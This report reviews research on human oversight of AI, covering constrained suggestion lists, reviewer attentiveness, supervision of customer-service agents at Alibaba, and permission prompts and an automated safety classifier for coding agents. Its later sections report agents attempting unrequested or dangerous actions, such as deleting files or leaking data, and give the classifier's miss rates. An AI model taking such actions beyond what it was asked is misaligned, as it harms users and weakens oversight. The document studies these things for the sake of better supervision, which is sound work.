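Even a small gain over the AI alone is unusual. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people working with an AI that outperformed them usually did worse than the AI alone, mostly in systems where they could overrule it freely. Here the players could not make a move that the AI rated as poor, but could use their judgment when several moves were nearly equally good. Straitouri and colleagues call the task a toy game and note that they used one value of ε for every situation. A system might do better by giving players more freedom where the AI's ratings are least reliable.

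### Correct answers that the list rules out

The main objection to a strict list is that it sometimes excludes the correct answer. A doctor who would have diagnosed ringworm on her own can't do so if the list offers only eczema and psoriasis. Straitouri and colleagues (2024) use the term "counterfactual harm" for cases where a person who would have been right alone is wrong because of the system.

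The table applies this to 1,000 patients with the same four probabilities as before. It assumes that the doctor, working alone, is right 70% of the time whichever condition the patient has.

| | Two labels | Three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses that the list makes impossible | 105 | 35 |
| Wrong diagnoses that the list helps her correct | 170 | 76 |
| Correct diagnoses in total (700 with no list) | 765 | 741 |

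The two-label list gives more correct diagnoses overall but does three times as much harm. Real lists might do less harm than this, because the cases a classifier gets badly wrong are often hard for doctors too, and a list can't harm a patient whom the doctor would have misdiagnosed anyway.

Straitouri and colleagues respond by letting the designer set a limit on the harm. People first answer the held-out cases without a list. The designer then counts the cases in which the person was right but the list would have left out the correct label. Nobody has to use the system, or suffer from it, to produce this count. With n held-out cases, a threshold is acceptable if

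(count + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

With 199 cases and a 5% limit, the count can be at most 9. If a clinic's patients were all like those in the table, it would have to use the three-label list, which would lose 24 correct diagnoses per 1,000 but avoid 70 harmful exclusions.

The researchers tested the method on people's answers to the noisy photographs. Every setting that could leave out a label caused some harm. When they limited harm to 1%, the most accurate settings exceeded the limit. So the designer can't choose a setting on accuracy alone, and must also decide how many extra correct answers justify causing one error by someone who would otherwise have answered correctly.

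The limit assumes that a shorter list never makes a person miss a label that is still on it. Experiments can check a weaker assumption, that shorter lists don't reduce people's average success when the correct label is on them. Under that assumption, the two-label list could harm anywhere from 10.5% to 36% of patients, a range too wide to be much use. The method also counts every wrong answer as equally bad, although missing a melanoma is much worse than mistaking eczema for psoriasis.

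The objection is stronger when the doctor has information that the classifier lacks. Suppose the patient with the rash mentions that she started a new antibiotic last week. A drug reaction is now a likely diagnosis, but the classifier, whose input didn't include the antibiotic, scored that diagnosis at only 0.05. A strict list stops the doctor from using the new information. The harm limit accounts for such cases only if doctors had the same kind of information when they answered the held-out cases, and even then the average can hide a rare exclusion.

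A shortlist can also reach its coverage target while nearly always leaving out uncommon conditions. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* tested a different scoring rule on collections of plant and animal images. With this rule, simulated users were more accurate on the labels they had done worst on, and only slightly less accurate on those they had done best on.

Another response is to let the person help write the list, as *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes. The person proposes a set of answers, and the system revises it under two requirements, which *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) explains. If the set includes the correct answer, the system must keep that answer with high probability. If it doesn't, the system must add the correct answer with high probability. In the rash example, the doctor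 would propose a drug reaction herself, so the system would usually leave it on the list. Over several rounds, people change their proposals in response to the system, so a designer can no longer set the thresholds from old records.

An off switch is a simpler safeguard. Straitouri and colleagues wrote in 2022 that experts may need to switch a strict system off in extreme circumstances, as pilots can with systems that normally restrict them. But if a doctor can switch the list off whenever she disagrees with it, the list is effectively lenient. A clinic could require her first to name a fact that the classifier lacked, such as the antibiotic, or to get a colleague's agreement. The experiments tested only lists that experts could always overrule and lists that they could never overrule, so they don't show whether such a rule would keep the accuracy of strict lists.

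### Whether people would accept a strict list

Participants in the photograph experiment could quit the study, but the consent form describes no option to do the task without lists. In the wildfire game, the researchers assigned the value of ε at random, and players could not select the excluded tiles. Both experiments therefore measure accuracy among people who had to use the system, but not whether people would choose to use it.

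The closest evidence on adoption concerns lenient lists. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, showed two groups the same 18 images, one with the classifier's single best guess and the other with a conformal list. Accuracy did not differ significantly, but the group with lists rated their trust in the model at 8.00 on average, compared with 5.87 in the other group. Trust ratings don't measure use, and people might trust a list less if it stopped them from giving their own answer. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) points out that the experimenters hand-picked the images to highlight cases such as those where the single guess was wrong.

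The forecasting experiments suggest that people might either accept or resist a shortlist. Participants were much more willing to use a model when they could change its output even slightly, and a list of two or three labels leaves people a real choice. But when the classifier is confident, the list may have only one label, which the person has to accept. That resembles delegating the decision to the model, which many participants declined to do.

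Where use is voluntary, a modest difference in uptake could cancel the advantage of strict lists. Suppose people are right 76% of the time when they decide alone, 86% with a lenient list and 88% with a strict one. If 80% of them use the lenient list and 60% the strict one, overall accuracy is 84.0% with the lenient list and 83.2% with the strict one. About 67% of people would have to use the strict list for it to match the lenient one.

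## Keeping reviewers attentive

Reviewers of an algorithm that is usually right rarely find errors, so they have good reason to check less. They may then miss the few cases that need correcting.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people put in less effort when the AI is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters to read 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview for a software job, judging only by mathematical ability. He built the applications from the records of people who had taken an international maths test, so he knew which decisions were correct. Recruiters clicked buttons to reveal parts of each application, and were paid an hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

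Some recruiters had no AI. The others had one that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and they knew its accuracy. The recruiters judged 12 practice applications with feedback, then 32 without feedback. The table gives estimates for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. The score out of 10 combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it.

| AI's own accuracy | Recruiters' correct decisions | Score out of 10 | Seconds per application |
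|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| 75% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| 85% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Over 99% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 60% longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a clear difference, but they did not open significantly more of the application. Recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI. This suggests that the worse AI made recruiters work harder, not that the better one made them less attentive.

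The paper's evidence on accuracy is much weaker than its evidence on time, although the HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua is a fellow, counts it among its foundational research. The one-point gap in correct decisions between the 75% and 85% groups could easily be chance (p = 0.52), and the gap in the confidence score is borderline (p = 0.05 and 0.06). The paper also says that recruiters with the worse AI learned to use it better, but their lead over unaided recruiters was about the same in both halves of the graded task.

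In *Human-AI collaboration*, a blog post on the experiment, Collins (2024) points out that the 85% AI would have been far more accurate without recruiters. Recruiters who used it lost about 11 points of accuracy by overruling it, while those with the 75% AI were about as accurate as their AI alone. So the employer's best choice would have been to use the better AI without recruiters rather than give recruiters a worse one. Collins also notes that the two groups' instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentage. One group read that its AI performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other read that its AI performed "well" and made "some". He expects the difference in time to replicate but not the difference in accuracy.

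### When checking less is sensible

A mathematical model also supports Dell'Acqua's argument. In it, a reviewer can either accept the AI's answer or make the effort to find the right answer for certain. Suppose the effort of checking offsets a tenth of the value of a right decision. If she is 85% sure the AI is right, she checks and decides correctly. If a better AI makes her 95% sure, she accepts its answer and is wrong one time in 20. Accuracy therefore falls when the AI becomes good enough that she stops checking, and recovers fully only as the AI approaches perfection.

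This works only if reviewers' effort leads them to the right answer. It suits an accountant who can compare an invoice with a bank record, but not the recruiters in the experiment, who were less accurate on their own than either imperfect AI.

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a different conclusion from a similar starting point. Theirs is also a model, not an experiment. A worker with a fixed number of hours sets up each project, lets the AI attempt it, and then spends *t* hours reviewing the result. The project succeeds with probability

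1 − e^−(A + t)

where A measures how capable the AI is. The worker chooses *t* to complete as many successful projects as she can. In the illustration below, she has 100 hours and each project takes one hour to set up.

| AI's success rate alone | What she believes it is | Review time per project | Projects | Share that succeed | Successful projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 1.15 hours | 47 | 68% | 32 |
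| 26% | 26% | 0.69 hours | 59 | 63% | 37 |
| 26% | 50% | None | 100 | 26% | 26 |
| 50% | 50% | None | 100 | 50% | 50 |

The model supports Dell'Acqua's claim that better AI lowers effort, and in this example it also lowers the success rate of each project. But if the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, her total output rises, because she spends the hours she saves on more projects. If she overrates it badly enough, she does worse than she would without AI. Underrating it only makes the gains smaller. Qi and Wang therefore suggest correcting workers' beliefs about what the AI can do, particularly where they overrate it.

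This reassuring result holds only if extra volume can make up for extra failures. That may be true of sales leads or first drafts. But a baggage screener who misses a bomb can't make up for it by screening more bags, so her employer needs her to check carefully even when she would rather not.

### Interfaces that make people think first

Cognitive forcing functions are features that interrupt a quick decision and make people think before they accept an output. Doctors already use some, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with AI advice:

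- People made their own decision first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.
- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The researchers compared the forcing designs with having no AI and with two ordinary designs that showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately.

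| Outcome | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Got the whole replacement right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Would like to use the system often (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

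Forcing reduced overreliance on the AI, but when the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design still did much worse than people who had no AI.

Forcing also did not improve accuracy across all the meals. The averages imply that when the AI was right, the share of people who found the right ingredient fell from about 72% to 67%, so forcing probably made them reject some good suggestions as well as bad ones. If those rates held elsewhere, forcing would raise accuracy only where the AI is wrong in more than about a fifth of cases. This threshold is rough because it comes from rounded averages, and the five-point fall could be noise. It still suggests that forcing is a poor fit for a very accurate algorithm, unless the errors it catches would do far more harm than losing some good advice.

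The effect on adoption is harder to establish. Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Their claim rests mainly on a correlation: people who trusted or liked the system less did better when the AI was wrong. That could be because distrustful people follow fewer bad suggestions, whichever design they use. Trust and desire to use the system did not differ statistically significantly between the forcing and ordinary designs, but people found the forcing designs significantly more complex.

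If the lower ratings are real, forcing designs involve a trade-off between adoption and accuracy, because they prevent some bad acceptances but may put users off. A right to adjust has the opposite effect, attracting users but letting them make bad changes. The researchers assigned the designs at random, so nobody could turn one down, and the study doesn't show how many users a forcing design would lose. But people with a forcing design found the right ingredient in 57% of meals, compared with 42% for people with no AI, so each ten-point drop in uptake would lower overall accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points.

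The benefit may also depend on the person. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding thinking got the whole replacement right 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without it. Other people got it right 6% of the time with forcing and 3% without it, a difference that could be chance. Forcing helped both groups about equally in finding the right ingredient, so the evidence of unequal benefit is mixed.

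Forcing also takes time. The German radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each screening exam that the software had tagged as normal, so adding a 30-second wait would nearly double that time. A designer could impose the wait only when the algorithm's confidence is low, but the wait would then not help reviewers catch mistakes it makes with high confidence.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

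The most common of these designs has reviewers make their own decision before they see the model's recommendation. It gave the best results in Green and Chen's bail experiment, though only by a small margin. A newer test suggests that people's gains may not last.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment modelled on RisCanvi, a tool that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. Officials confirm or change RisCanvi's rating, and they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, according to a figure the paper cites. In the experiment, 150 people from Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and participants could confirm its rating or choose high, medium or low themselves. The AI was right in the first two cases and contradicted the witnesses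 in the third.

Half the participants gave their own rating before they saw the AI's. The other half dealt with the AI's rating first and then gave their own. In the third case, where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged first gave the right rating, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the AI's rating first.

That comparison covers only the ratings people gave without the AI's answer on the screen. When they had to confirm or change the AI's rating, 43.2% of those who had judged first were right, compared with 34.2% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Many people who had judged the case correctly therefore abandoned their answer minutes later. Only 10 of the 74 people who judged first ended up with the AI's rating, while 32 gave the rating the evidence supported and the other 32 chose "medium".

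Moving to the middle can be reasonable when a second opinion contradicts yours and you don't know how reliable it is. The researchers never told participants how often the AI was wrong, because officials who use such systems usually don't know either. An accuracy figure might have helped people decide how far to move.

A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, gave the same result. The AI was wrong in three of the cases. Of the people who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's rating, 31.3% got all three right after seeing it, compared with 29.5% of the others.

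When a reviewer judges a case before seeing the AI's answer, the organisation reliably gets a record of her independent view. It can then send any disagreement with the AI to someone else instead of asking her to settle it. Agudo and colleagues recommend something similar, in which the AI gives a second opinion and an outside auditor or committee resolves any conflict. But judging first saves no labour, since a person has to judge every case in full.

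### Planted errors

Reviewers still rarely find a mistake with any of these interfaces. Qi and Wang cite Bastani and Cachon's study of contracts, which found that more reliable AI can make it harder to reward people for staying vigilant. For example, suppose a check takes effort that the reviewer values at 50 cents, and catching an error earns her $10. Checking is worthwhile only if the AI is wrong more than 5% of the time. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the reward has to exceed $50.

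An employer can instead raise the error rate by planting mistakes, called seeded test cases, for the reviewer to find. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time and the employer plants errors in another 5% of outputs, checking pays again at the original $10.

Airports test baggage screeners with artificial threats, a method called threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. After the screener clears or stops the bag, the software displays a message that the threat was artificial. She then looks at the X-ray again without the added picture, in case the bag also contains a real threat.

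People miss more targets simply because the targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Planted threats make targets less rare, but a practical rate for an airport is still far below half.

The tests also measure each screener's performance. A screener who sees 600 bags in a shift, with a planted threat in one of every 50, gets 12 tests. If she catches 80% of planted threats in the long run, her score for one shift will typically be off by about 12 percentage points by chance, but after 20 shifts the typical error is under 3 points. The airport also has to count how often she stops harmless bags, because someone who stopped every bag would catch every planted threat. A good score shows only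 how well she detects the kinds of threat in the picture library, and regular screeners may come to recognise some of the pictures.

If each test takes 20 seconds, 12 of them take four minutes a shift. A less obvious problem is that nearly every weapon the screener sees is fake, so she might start to assume that they all are. This is why the message must not appear until she has responded.

Planting errors in an algorithm's output is riskier than adding a picture to an X-ray. A hospital that plants a false "all clear" has to withdraw it before it reaches the patient, even if the reviewer misses it. In the example above, the reviewer would also see six times as many errors as the AI really makes. People in the 2015 forecasting experiments became less willing to use a model after seeing it err, so the reviewer should learn straight away which errors the employer planted. The advantage of planting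 errors is that the employer knows the right answer to every planted case, so it can test reviewers even where real outcomes take years to appear or never do.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer can regain her attention as soon as she has a reason to check, but may not regain a skill she has stopped practising. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this loss of skill at four Polish centres, which began using AI in late 2021 to point out possible polyps during bowel examinations. Afterwards, doctors examined some patients with the AI and others without it, depending on the date.

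The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648. The plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The before-and-after design had no comparison group of centres that never used the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the rate. The patients may have differed between the two periods in ways that adjusting for age and sex doesn't capture. The centres also did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully.

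Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors had not necessarily lost any skill. They were experienced, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise a polyp. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark polyps, and looked less actively on days when it was off. A study that took the AI away for several weeks could help distinguish these explanations, because a habit should fade quickly but a lost skill would need retraining.

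### Why one session can mislead

Most of the experiments on attention lasted less than an hour, which is too short for either change to show. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in users' behaviour over time. They define four effects a trial could measure. The example uses invented figures for the share of errors a reviewer catches after six months in the job.

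| Her experience with the AI | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| Has never used it | 70% |
| Uses it today for the first time | 80% |
| Has used it throughout and uses it today | 74% |
| Has used it throughout but works without it today | 64% |

The immediate effect is the gain on first use, here 10 percentage points. The habituation effect is the change from getting used to the AI, here a loss of 6 points. Their sum is the global effect, the 4 points an employer would gain in the long run. The skilling effect compares an experienced user who has lost access with someone who never had it, and here it is also a loss of 6 points.

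A one-session experiment would measure the gain of 10 points but miss the later decline in people's own skill. It could also underestimate the AI's benefit if people need practice to learn when the AI is reliable. A longer trial doesn't solve the problem if it switches the AI on and off at random for the same people. In this example, it would compare 74% with 64% and again find a gain of 10 points, because the people working without the AI have already become worse at the task.

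The Polish figures show how this could happen. After doctors began using the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients examined with it and 22.4% of those examined without it. That comparison alone favours the AI, but both rates are below the earlier rate of 28.4%. The Colorado child-welfare trial could have the same weakness, since the same teams handled families with and without a risk score.

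Wang and Baiocchi propose a design that can measure all four effects. Some people always have the AI, some never do, some start using it at different times, and some start with it and lose it at different times. On any given day, the researchers can compare new users, experienced users, people who have just lost access and people who never had it. Because the design divides people into more groups, its estimates are less precise than those of a simple trial of the same size. An employer who can't run such a trial could still keep a few staff off the AI at first and have regular users work some cases without it.

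## AI agents that people supervise at work

Most of the reviewers described so far judged one output at a time. An AI agent takes a series of actions, such as finding a customer's order, issuing a refund and notifying the customer, to reach a goal. Its supervisor has to judge whether each action is right and also decide when to step in.

Small error rates add up over a series of actions. If an agent gets each action right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 100 actions without a mistake only 37% of the time. An early mistake can also lead to worse ones. If the commuter's phone could act on its own forecast, it might wrongly predict a two-hour delay, cancel her first meeting and offer the slot to someone else. She could easily correct the forecast but might not get the slot back.

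Stepping in at the first sign of trouble wastes effort, because agents often recover by themselves. If a supervisor needs five minutes to take over now and 15 to take over after the agent fails, then by waiting she spends, on average, 15 minutes multiplied by the chance of failure. She should therefore take over now only if that chance is above one third. The threshold falls as late repairs take longer, and it is close to zero for mistakes that nobody can undo.

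### Customer service at Alibaba

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace. It covered 647 customer service workers and 680,676 text chats in August 2024. An AI agent was launched after the first two weeks, and for the next 17 days 302 workers supervised it while the other 345 worked without it.

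Alibaba classed a chat as suitable for the agent if it was about a standard problem that the agent could resolve alone. Only 5.8% of chats qualified. Workers with the agent supervised it on these chats and handled all the others themselves, typically with about three chats open at once. They could watch the agent's chats and take over at any point. Two monitoring programs also handed chats to them, one when a customer's request was beyond the agent's abilities and the other when the customer seemed frustrated. After a takeover, the worker finished the chat.

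| Effect of the agent | Suitable chats | Other chats | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of chat | −15% | −2% | −3% |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | −0.41 | +0.09 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Customers who returned with the same problem within a week | +2.3 points (not significant) | +0.2 points (not significant) | +0.3 points (not significant) |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent did not materially change how often customers got their problems solved. This is less certain for the suitable chats, because the rise in returning customers was 2.5 points and statistically significant when the researchers analysed the data by hour instead of by day.

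The higher ratings on other chats are a real benefit of the arrangement, because workers who had the agent switched away from those chats slightly less often. Weighted by the number of chats, this gain of about 0.09 outweighs the loss on the few chats the agent took. But if the gain per chat stayed the same, the agent would start to lower average ratings once it took more than about 18% of chats.

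### Which interventions helped

Workers finished 65% of the chats that the agent started. To see when this helped, the researchers paired each of the agent's chats with one that a worker had handled alone, matching them on factors such as the type of problem, the worker's record and the tone of the customer's first message. The table converts the reported changes in length from a logarithmic scale to ordinary percentages.

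| How the chat went | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Returning customers | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Program handed over a request beyond the agent's abilities | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Worker stepped in first | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (borderline) | −0.52 |
| Program handed over a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |

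Workers who took over for technical reasons matched the ratings of fully human service, though the chats took longer. Workers did much worse when they took over chats with customers who were already frustrated. Wang and colleagues argue that timing explains the difference, since the program that looked for frustration usually acted late in the chat. Workers who stepped in on their own judgment did so earlier and got better results.

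This comparison probably exaggerates how badly late takeovers worked. The program picked only chats in which the customer had become frustrated. The matched chats were similar only at the start, and many would have gone well, so some of the 0.93-point gap would appear even if the agent upset no more customers than people did.

The researchers also found that workers put less effort into frustrated customers, sending 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with about 10 in other takeovers. They suggest that workers gave up on chats they thought they couldn't save. But the agent had already exchanged more messages with these customers before the takeover, so workers may have had less left to ask. Workers showed frustrated customers about as much empathy as they showed customers in other takeovers.

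Two thirds of the agent's loss in ratings came from chats where nobody intervened, and less than a fifth came from chats with frustrated customers. The total loss was about 0.45 points, found by multiplying each change in rating by its share of chats and adding the results. Selection can't easily explain the loss in the unsupervised chats, because neither the worker nor the programs had a reason to step in. Customers did not return more often afterwards, so Wang and colleagues suspect that they disliked the agent's style of communication, which faster takeovers would not fix.

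Wang and colleagues also consider whether companies should separate supervision from ordinary customer service. Specialist supervisors might notice trouble sooner, but they would spend their days with angry customers and could lose touch with the work. Workers who do both jobs keep their skills and give more attention to difficult chats, but they may step in too late. The researchers recommend neither arrangement for every company and suggest training the monitoring program to detect frustration earlier. Their experiment tested only the combined role, so the benefits of specialists are a prediction.

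Alibaba could also pay workers a bonus for rescuing the agent's chats, which might encourage earlier takeovers without a separate team. Workers earned a quality bonus on the chats that the agent couldn't take, but the paper describes their pay for the agent's chats as depending only on volume.

An earlier form of AI help at Alibaba left the worker in charge of each message. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of a chat, which the worker could use, edit or ignore. Average ratings rose and chats got shorter, while the number of returning customers did not change significantly. But the best workers got lower ratings and more returning customers, although they used the drafts less than others. The researchers think the assistant disrupted the way those workers juggled several chats. The two experiments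 covered different kinds of problem, so they don't show that drafting is better than supervised action. But approving a draft at least lets the worker fix its tone before the customer reads it.

### Permission prompts in coding agents

Coding agents write software and run commands on the user's computer. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that a developer therefore has both the agent's code and its actions to check. She can read the code afterwards, but it may not show that the agent deleted a file while writing it.

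Many agents ask for permission before they act. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask by default before every file change and every command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, this kept users from starting a large task and walking away.

Claude Code users approve nearly all of its requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93%, and the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying attention after many prompts. The rates alone don't prove this, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they are willing to refuse it. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach,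 not because they have spotted a danger.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) finds that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. The technology news site The Decoder, however, describes the rise in interruptions as slight.

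A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing a prompt and has less need to interrupt it, so some of the extra interruptions may only replace refusals. Users also interrupt mostly for reasons other than preventing harm. In 32% of interruptions they supply technical information or a correction, and 17% happen because the agent is slow or doing too much. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. Anthropic collected these data on its own product, and its AI model, Claude, classified the reasons for interrupting.

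Agents can help decide when people should step in, by stopping to ask questions. Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not be asking at the right moments.

### A program that answers the prompts

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with an automated check. The agent can read files, search, and edit files inside the project without any check, partly because users can review those edits later. A second AI model, the classifier, checks every other action. Based on the user's messages and the proposed action, it blocks the action if it appears dangerous and the user has not authorised it. The agent then looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide. Auto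 mode routes actions by risk, as in breast screening, except that software also handles most of the risky cases.

Anthropic's engineering account gives the classifier's error rates.

| Test | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 actions by Anthropic's staff | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions allowed, out of 52 from real sessions | 17% |
| Dangerous actions allowed, out of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |

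The 17% represents about nine mistakes in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The test therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which might be harder for the classifier to catch as well. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

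The company's later publication claims that few people refuse dangerous commands when asked for permission. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

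Developers probably protect their own files better than the testers protected the environment set up for the study, where a dangerous command threatened nothing of theirs. The decline during the session is harder to dismiss, unless the quickest and least careful testers were also the ones who reached 50 prompts. As with baggage screeners, a full comparison would also count false alarms, but Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode stopped in this study.

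Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because these are shares of flagged sessions rather than all sessions, flagging more harmless sessions in auto mode would lower that mode's share even if it prevented no harm. The comparison is also limited because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

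Based on these results, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its main individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps on those plans. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves when the agent works on live systems. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has an automatic review mode.

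### How users decide in independent studies

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

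About 77% of these users said they look more closely when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. 69% said they interrupt or redirect the agent while it works, and 52% check the result at the end. These figures are self-reported, and the researchers recruited participants partly through their own contacts and social media, so actual habits may be less careful.

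People who don't write software face similar decisions when an agent handles their email or shopping. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 of them to supervise a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group decided whether to approve each action, another had an automated reviewer, and a third wrote rules in advance. The rules covered spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information, and each could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

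The standing rules cut the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 but gave less protection. People with rules blocked about 40% of unrequested actions, letting 148 of 245 through. The differences Yan reports imply that people who approved each action blocked about 60% and the automated reviewer group about 54%. The rules also did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and they approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Yan describes this as a gap between stating a preference and committing to a rule. But "ask" was often sensible, because spending, sending and deleting each included actions that the user's task required, and "never" would have blocked those too. Narrower rules, such as a spending limit or a list of approved recipients, might have let people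 commit in advance.

Yan's participants were much better at stopping unwanted actions than Anthropic's testers, although neither group was supervising anything of its own. The number of prompts may explain part of the difference. Yan's participants saw at most 18, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. Yan's participants could also understand an email or a purchase without technical knowledge. People may therefore review an agent's actions fairly well if they see only a few and a reasonable share of those need a decision.

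Software could also use past decisions to learn which requests to approve. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) studied how users decide whether to grant access to their data, with the aim of automating those decisions. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because software that learns from a tired user's clicks would approve too much.

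### One task under three kinds of supervision

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, however capable it is. As a hypothetical example, an agent takes 100 actions of ten seconds each, about 17 minutes of work, and makes four mistakes. A simple filter labels 20 of the actions as risky, including three of the mistakes.

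The supervisor takes 15 seconds to answer each prompt, and the agent waits for her. She catches 20% of the mistakes she is asked about if she answers 100 prompts, and 60% if she answers only 20. If she watches the agent instead, she notices a quarter of its mistakes before they take effect and another quarter afterwards. She also stops the agent once unnecessarily, and each stop takes a minute.

| Supervision | Prompts | Mistakes that take effect | Delay |
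|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 100 | 3.2 | 25 minutes |
| Approve only risky actions | 20 | 2.2 | 5 minutes |
| Watch and interrupt | 0 | 3.0 | 3 minutes |

Approving every action more than doubles the length of the task and stops the fewest mistakes. It would stop more mistakes than risk-based approval only if the supervisor caught at least 45% of them across all 100 prompts. A very careful supervisor might manage that on a short task.

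Risk-based approval depends on how well the filter identifies dangerous actions. One of the 2.2 mistakes that take effect is an action that the filter labelled as safe, so the supervisor never saw it. If the filter missed two of the four mistakes instead of one, 2.8 would take effect. Replacing the supervisor with a classifier that misses 17% of dangerous actions would reduce the number from 2.2 to about 1.5, but the mistake that the filter missed would still take effect.

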